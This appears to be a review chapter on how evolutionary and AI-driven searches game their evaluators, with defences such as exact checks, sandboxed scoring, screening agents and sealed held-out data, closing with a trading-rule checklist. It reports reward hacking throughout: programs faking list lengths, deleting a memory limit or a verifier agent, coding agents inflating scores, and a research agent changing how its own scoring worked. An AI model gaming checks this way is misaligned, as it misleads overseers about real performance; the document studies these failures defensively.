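A list of known exploits can't cover new ones. In one run, a program created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant. Python allows this, so a list of five points can report a length of 500. An evaluator that uses the reported length to count points would then give a false score, even though the scoring rule looks correct.

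The study had no comparison group without the critique agent and doesn't report how many exploits the agent caught or missed. Bäuerle and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, acknowledge that the evidence for their tools' effectiveness is limited. The critique itself takes little work, but participants typically ran a series of short experiments, closing loopholes as they found them, before they trusted the set-up enough to run it for several days. Unlike most other users, they also had no strict limits on computing costs.

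Some participants tracked a strict score alongside one that gave partial credit. One of them wanted to cut every edge of a geometric object with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in higher dimensions) as possible. Partial credit for cutting most of the edges would guide the search, but the participant warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. One suggestion was a heavy penalty for missed edges. Another safeguard is to keep a separate record of the best candidate with no violations, so that partial credit guides the search but doesn't determine what counts as a success.

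### Inspecting the winners

A score doesn't show how a candidate got it. The mathematicians rarely read the winning programs, which could run to more than 1,000 lines. They looked at pictures of the objects the programs had built and checked whether the score was rising by more than chance or rounding could explain.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of what inspection can find. Both involve reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts to reach a character called the Oracle, a task on which earlier methods had often failed. Its recorded games showed that it never left the first level. It ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change their appearance at random, and waited until one looked like the Oracle.

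In the other case, a controller for a fusion reactor kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It did so with magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under mechanical strain. The score did not include strain, so it could not reveal the problem. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, and the team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it. The new version worked without the strain.

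*AI Finds A Way* is a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues and shares two of its authors. Its 26 first-hand anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, extend the record from evolution to reinforcement learning, language models and scientific discovery. It also adds cases where the evaluator is itself a trained model. The NetHack case suggests that when weaker searches fail to game a fitness function, this is poor evidence that a stronger search will fail too. Neither collection can show how often gaming happens.

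Exploits are easier to spot when people can read the candidate solution. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used GEPA to evolve a language model's instructions on tasks whose scores had known weaknesses. The evolved instructions described the exploits in plain language, and deleting those passages reduced the unwanted behaviour while keeping the legitimate gains. Reading the instructions can't reveal an exploit that the model uses without being told to. Long evolved prompts also contain useless instructions that make them harder to read, so the paper explored a way to shorten them.

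### Checking the answer exactly

An evaluator that checks the whole answer leaves fewer faults to exploit. Cheng and colleagues learned this from a program that divides the work of a language model's many specialised parts, called experts, among computer chips. One candidate balanced the load very well by giving no weight to 97% of the experts, so the researchers then required at least one copy of every expert.

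A mathematical bound can sometimes rule out exploits that testing misses. AlphaEvolve's programs exploited evaluators that checked only at sample points whether a function fell below zero. If the function's slope never exceeds L in either direction and the sample points are h apart, its value can't fall by more than Lh/2 between a point and the middle of the next gap. A function that is at least Lh/2 at every sample point is therefore never negative between them. The function −sin²(10πx) has a slope of up to 31.4, so with points 0.1 apart it would need to be at least 1.57 at each of them. The check rejects it because it is zero at all of them. The check also rejects functions that are never negative but come close to zero, unless the designer uses a finer grid, which takes longer to check.

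A known limit on the score is cheaper still. In the problem of packing 26 circles into a square with sides of 1, the circles' total area can't exceed 1, so πΣr² ≤ 1. For a given Σr², the sum of the radii is largest when they are all equal, which gives

Σr ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

Any score above 2.88 must be false, although a false score of 2.7 would pass.

The strongest check is a formal proof that a computer can verify. It guarantees that the statement is true as written, but not that the statement matches what the designer meant. It also doesn't help with a trading rule, because no proof can establish what prices will do.

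### Keeping candidates away from the evaluator

AlphaEvolve's programs can't edit their evaluator, but the false list shows that this protection isn't enough. The evaluator also has to treat whatever a candidate returns as untrusted. In a safer design, the evaluator runs each candidate in a separate process, accepts only plain numbers from it and does the counting itself.

Limiting which parts of a program the search may edit protects the code around them. Cheng and colleagues compared small edits within a marked block with rewrites of the whole file, and report that rewrites made gaming significantly more frequent and more subtle. They give examples but no rates:

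| Task | What a wider edit made possible |
|---|---|
| Placing AI models on chips | The program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, then caught the resulting error and carried on |
| Sending data between cloud regions | The program left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90% |
| Improving a team of AI agents | The search removed the agent that checked the others' work |

In the last task, the score was 1/(1 + number of failures). The count included verification failures, which a team with no verifier cannot have. The original team completed 40% of a separate set of programming tasks. Two searches that were more restricted in what they could edit raised this to 47% and 53%, but the search that could remove agents lowered it to 30%.

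Small edits make it harder to reach a completely different design. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing any code from the file that the search doesn't need to change. A marked block still can't prevent a program from returning an incomplete answer, so the evaluator needs its own checks.

### A second agent that screens candidates

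In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tested a search system called Vesper on the 26-circle problem. Coding agents write the candidate programs. After scoring, a second agent reads each program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags as exploits can't become parents, so those exploits can't spread through the population.

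They ran each version twice, with a budget of 40 million tokens per run. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex or its cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote the programs, and the cheaper model always did the screening. In half the versions, agents could consult a database of past attempts.

| Model and database | Share flagged | Candidates, screened | Candidates, unscreened | Best valid score, screened | Best valid score, unscreened |
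|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, with database | 16.6% | 568 | 742 | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, without | 7.8% | 338 | 452 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Mini, with database | 0% | 87 | 90 | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| Mini, without | 0% | 101 | 110 | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

With the stronger model, reported scores went above 10 billion in unscreened searches but no higher than 2.636 in screened ones, so screening kept the most blatant exploits from winning. It also used tokens, which left the stronger model with about a quarter fewer candidates. With the weaker model, screening found nothing to remove.

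With the stronger model, screening tied on best valid score in one comparison and did worse in the other, although Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that it improved the search. Vesper chose 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring candidates, which may have kept valid programs reproducing even when exploits scored highest. Two runs per version are also too few to detect small differences.

The flag rates don't measure how accurate the screening was, because some flagged programs may have been valid and some exploits may have passed. The finding that stronger models exploit evaluators more often is based on two models and one task. Improving the evaluator may also be more worthwhile than adding a screening agent. In Oved and colleagues' runs on the same circle problem, no exploits got past an evaluator that checked the whole answer.

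### When the evaluator is a model

A trained model can score things that no formula captures, but a search can find inputs that the model scores wrongly. *AI Finds A Way* describes Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. The search kept an archive of varied prompts and changed them repeatedly. A prompt's fitness was a second model's estimate of the probability that the resulting answer was unsafe.

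Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search also exploited errors in the scoring model. The evolved prompts were so unlike ordinary text that the model began to label safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. The team replaced the score with a judge that compares candidates, which was harder to game. The account gives no figures for either version.

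Having a judge compare candidates in pairs, instead of scoring each one separately, may make a fitness function harder to game because an inflated score is permanent. If a useless prompt scores 0.99, a real attack that scores 0.95 can never replace it, but a judge that sees the answers to both prompts side by side can still prefer the real attack. Comparing every pair of 100 candidates takes 4,950 judgments instead of 100, but an archive needs only one comparison for each new prompt, against the prompt it would replace. A comparison doesn't show whether either candidate is good, and the judge can still be wrong about both.

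Another defence is to limit the information given to the judge. ACES, a system that evolved programming puzzles, tried to cover every combination of ten skills. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills that each one required. When the search started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use, and the second copied them into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. Both this fix and the limit of "yes" or "no" replies in AlphaEvolve's guessing game blocked an exploit by removing information, some of which may have been accurate.

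### Wider tests and simpler candidates

Testing candidates under varied conditions makes it harder for them to succeed by fitting one set of conditions. For example, shuffling the order of food and poison stopped evolved networks from relying on the two alternating. Varied tests take more computation for each candidate.

The systems study's evidence for variety is weaker than its advice suggests. One task was to run jobs cheaply on cloud computers that the provider can take back at any time. Cheng and colleagues write that programs evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on new patterns. But the appendix they cite compares evolution on 3% of the training data with evolution on all of it, and reports similar results.

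Another experiment on the same task varied how much detail the language model received about each program's results. The evolved programs cut costs by 7.7% when the model received only the overall cost, 13.0% when it also received the five worst cases, and 10.2% when it received a full breakdown of every case. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting. A designer can therefore reduce overfitting by giving the model less detail, as well as by testing more.

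Limits on complexity leave a candidate less room to memorise the data. For example, adding a complexity penalty improved the average test result of Becker and Seshadri's trading rules. In the systems study, one search's 174-line program for repairing faulty network measurements worked better on noisy data than another search's 868-line program, though the two searches differed in other ways, so length may not be the reason. But a strict limit can exclude good solutions. In one of the systems tested, GPT-5 wrote three to four times as much code as Gemini 3 on tasks that needed three or more techniques, and got better results.

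### How repeated looks use up a held-out set

Held-out data gives a fair test of a strategy only while it has no influence on that strategy. If a researcher tests a strategy, dislikes the result, changes the strategy and tests again, the researcher is selecting strategies by their held-out results, and the held-out data has become part of the fitness function.

If each worthless strategy has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of k independent strategies passes is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

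| Looks at the held-out data | Chance that a worthless strategy passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The damage can happen faster when each new strategy builds on the last result. The search that changed one coin-toss bet at a time would have reached a perfect score just as quickly if someone had labelled the 50 tosses "held-out".

Allen and Karjalainen avoided this by testing on years after their selection period. MadEvolve was less strict. It added its penalty for adjustable numbers because of bad results on 2025 prices, so those prices had influenced the design before the final test.

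Setting data aside and testing on it only once avoids the problem, but the researcher gets only one result and can't use it to improve the strategy. The next best protection is a complete record of trials, including abandoned runs. Others can use it to calculate a correction such as the deflated Sharpe ratio, though no correction can account for unrecorded trials.

### Can the search itself reduce gaming?

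Two recent studies report less gaming without any change to the score itself. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied evolution strategies to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion of them. Each round makes N copies of the model, adds a different set of small random numbers εₙ to each copy's weights, and scores the copies. The new weights are

θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ,

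where θ is the old weights, α sets the size of the step and Zₙ is a copy's score in standard deviations above or below the average. The model therefore moves towards the changes that scored well. Thirty copies per round were enough.

One test rewarded a model with 7 billion weights for short answers. The score was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, so if the correct answer is "Red", any three characters get the maximum score.

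The comparison method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes a model more likely to repeat answers that score above their group's average. GRPO can include a penalty for moving away from the original model. The table shows averages from four runs per setting. Higher scores are better, and a large distance from the original model suggests that the model may have lost some of its original abilities.

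| Method | Penalty weight | Score | Distance from original model | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None seen |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None seen |
| Evolution strategies, smaller steps | No penalty | 0.889 | 0.274 | None seen |
| Evolution strategies, larger steps | No penalty | 0.919 | 0.813 | None seen |

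The figures leave out models that gave nonsense answers. Evolution strategies matched GRPO's scores without needing a penalty to prevent nonsense answers, but a larger penalty also stopped these answers under GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies are harder to game because they improve the average score of a neighbourhood of similar models. Suppose a model that does the task as intended scores 1, as do 90% of its slightly altered copies, while the rest score 0. The neighbourhood averages 0.9. An exploit that scores 3 but works in only 5% of the copies averages 0.15, so the search favours the intended solution. If the exploit worked in 60% of the copies, it would average 1.8 and win. An exploit that scores 10 billion, like those in Vesper's unscreened runs, would win even at 5%. The explanation is a hypothesis, and the evidence on gaming comes from one model and one task.

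The other study, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used two scores. Research agents worked on tasks and saw a public score for each attempt. An outer search rewrote the agents' code and kept a new version only if its solutions scored better on private data that the agents couldn't see. An agent that gamed the public score would usually gain nothing on the private one.

In eight days, the outer search graded up to 100 agents and accepted seven rewrites. The researchers then measured gaming on kernel tasks, which had played no part in selection. They checked whether faster kernels also sped up the training of a whole model. Across 38 combinations of kernel and model, the rate of gaming fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% halfway through the search and 32% at the end. The rate was also 39% for a version that people had developed over two years.

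Those percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases out of 38. The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, and the final agent's lead over the human-developed one could easily be due to chance. The rates come from one line of agents in one of three runs. No comparison run used a single score for both purposes, so the study can't show that separating the scores caused the decline. Other changes could have contributed. For example, the final agent reminded its language model in every prompt that a private test would follow.

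The private score also became part of the outer search, because it decided which agents survived. The researchers therefore used four outside benchmarks for the real test, and the final agent matched or beat the human-developed one on all four. The agent's new code included a fix for a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. The fix was useful, but it is also a warning about locked evaluators, because it means that an agent under evaluation could change how its own scoring worked.

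### A checklist for one trading rule

Here is how the remedies might fit together for a rule that decides each day whether to hold Treasury bills or a fund tracking the S&P 500, using prices and dividends from 1986 to 2025. The thresholds are examples.

1. **State the goal in words.** The rule should grow faster after costs than a fixed mix of the fund and bills with the same average holding of shares, and should never fall more than 35% from a peak. If the rule holds shares 60% of the time, the comparison is a mix with 60% in shares.

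2. **Seal the final data and set the pass mark.** Use 1986–2005 to evolve rules and 2006–2015 to choose between finalists, and give 2016–2025 to a colleague. To pass, the rule's return above the mix must be at least 1.64 standard errors above zero, which over ten years means a Sharpe ratio of 0.52 for that extra return. A worthless rule has a 5% chance of passing. A good rule with a true ratio of 0.5 would pass slightly less than half the time, so decide now whether that is acceptable.

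3. **Write the score.** Average the yearly logarithmic return above the mix, subtract 0.0002 for each node in the rule's tree, and subtract any part of the worst fall beyond 35%. A rule with 100 nodes then has to earn an extra 2% a year to justify its size, and one with ten nodes only 0.2%.

4. **Attack the score.** Ask a colleague or a language model for a bad rule that would do well. One answer is a rule that avoids only 19 October 1987, when the index fell by 20.5%. Over 20 years, that single day is worth about 1.1% a year. Capping each year's contribution at 0.10 cuts this to 0.5%. Then score some rules with known answers. Always holding bills should earn zero before the charge for nodes. Tossing a coin each day should lose about 13% a year if each switch costs 0.1%.

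5. **Lock the evaluator.** Build rules only from approved inputs. Run the evaluator as a separate program that receives one yes-or-no signal per day and trades at the next day's opening price. Change all the prices after a chosen date and confirm that no earlier signal changes.

6. **Make the test harder than reality.** Charge twice the expected trading cost. Score each rule with normal timing and again with an extra day's delay, and keep the lower score. This doubles the computation, but it removes rules that depend on stale prices or perfect execution.

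7. **Record every trial.** Ten runs with 500 starting rules and 50 further generations of 500 make 255,000 candidates. If they were all worthless and independent, the best would still have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.0 over the 20 years. Add any runs that were abandoned or restarted.

8. **Inspect the finalists and freeze one.** Test the winner of each run on 2006–2015, simplify its tree and list the periods when it was out of the market. Reject a rule if its whole advantage comes from two or three of them. Save the chosen rule, the evaluator and the pass mark where nobody can edit them.

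9. **Open the sealed data once.** Suppose the rule beats the mix by 1.5% a year, and the difference between them has a volatility of 6%. The ratio is 0.25, or 0.8 standard errors above zero, so the rule fails. It needed 3.1% a year. The result doesn't prove that the rule is worthless, but the investor should keep the mix. If the designer adjusts the rule and tries again, 2016–2025 becomes training data, and the next clean test has to wait for new prices.
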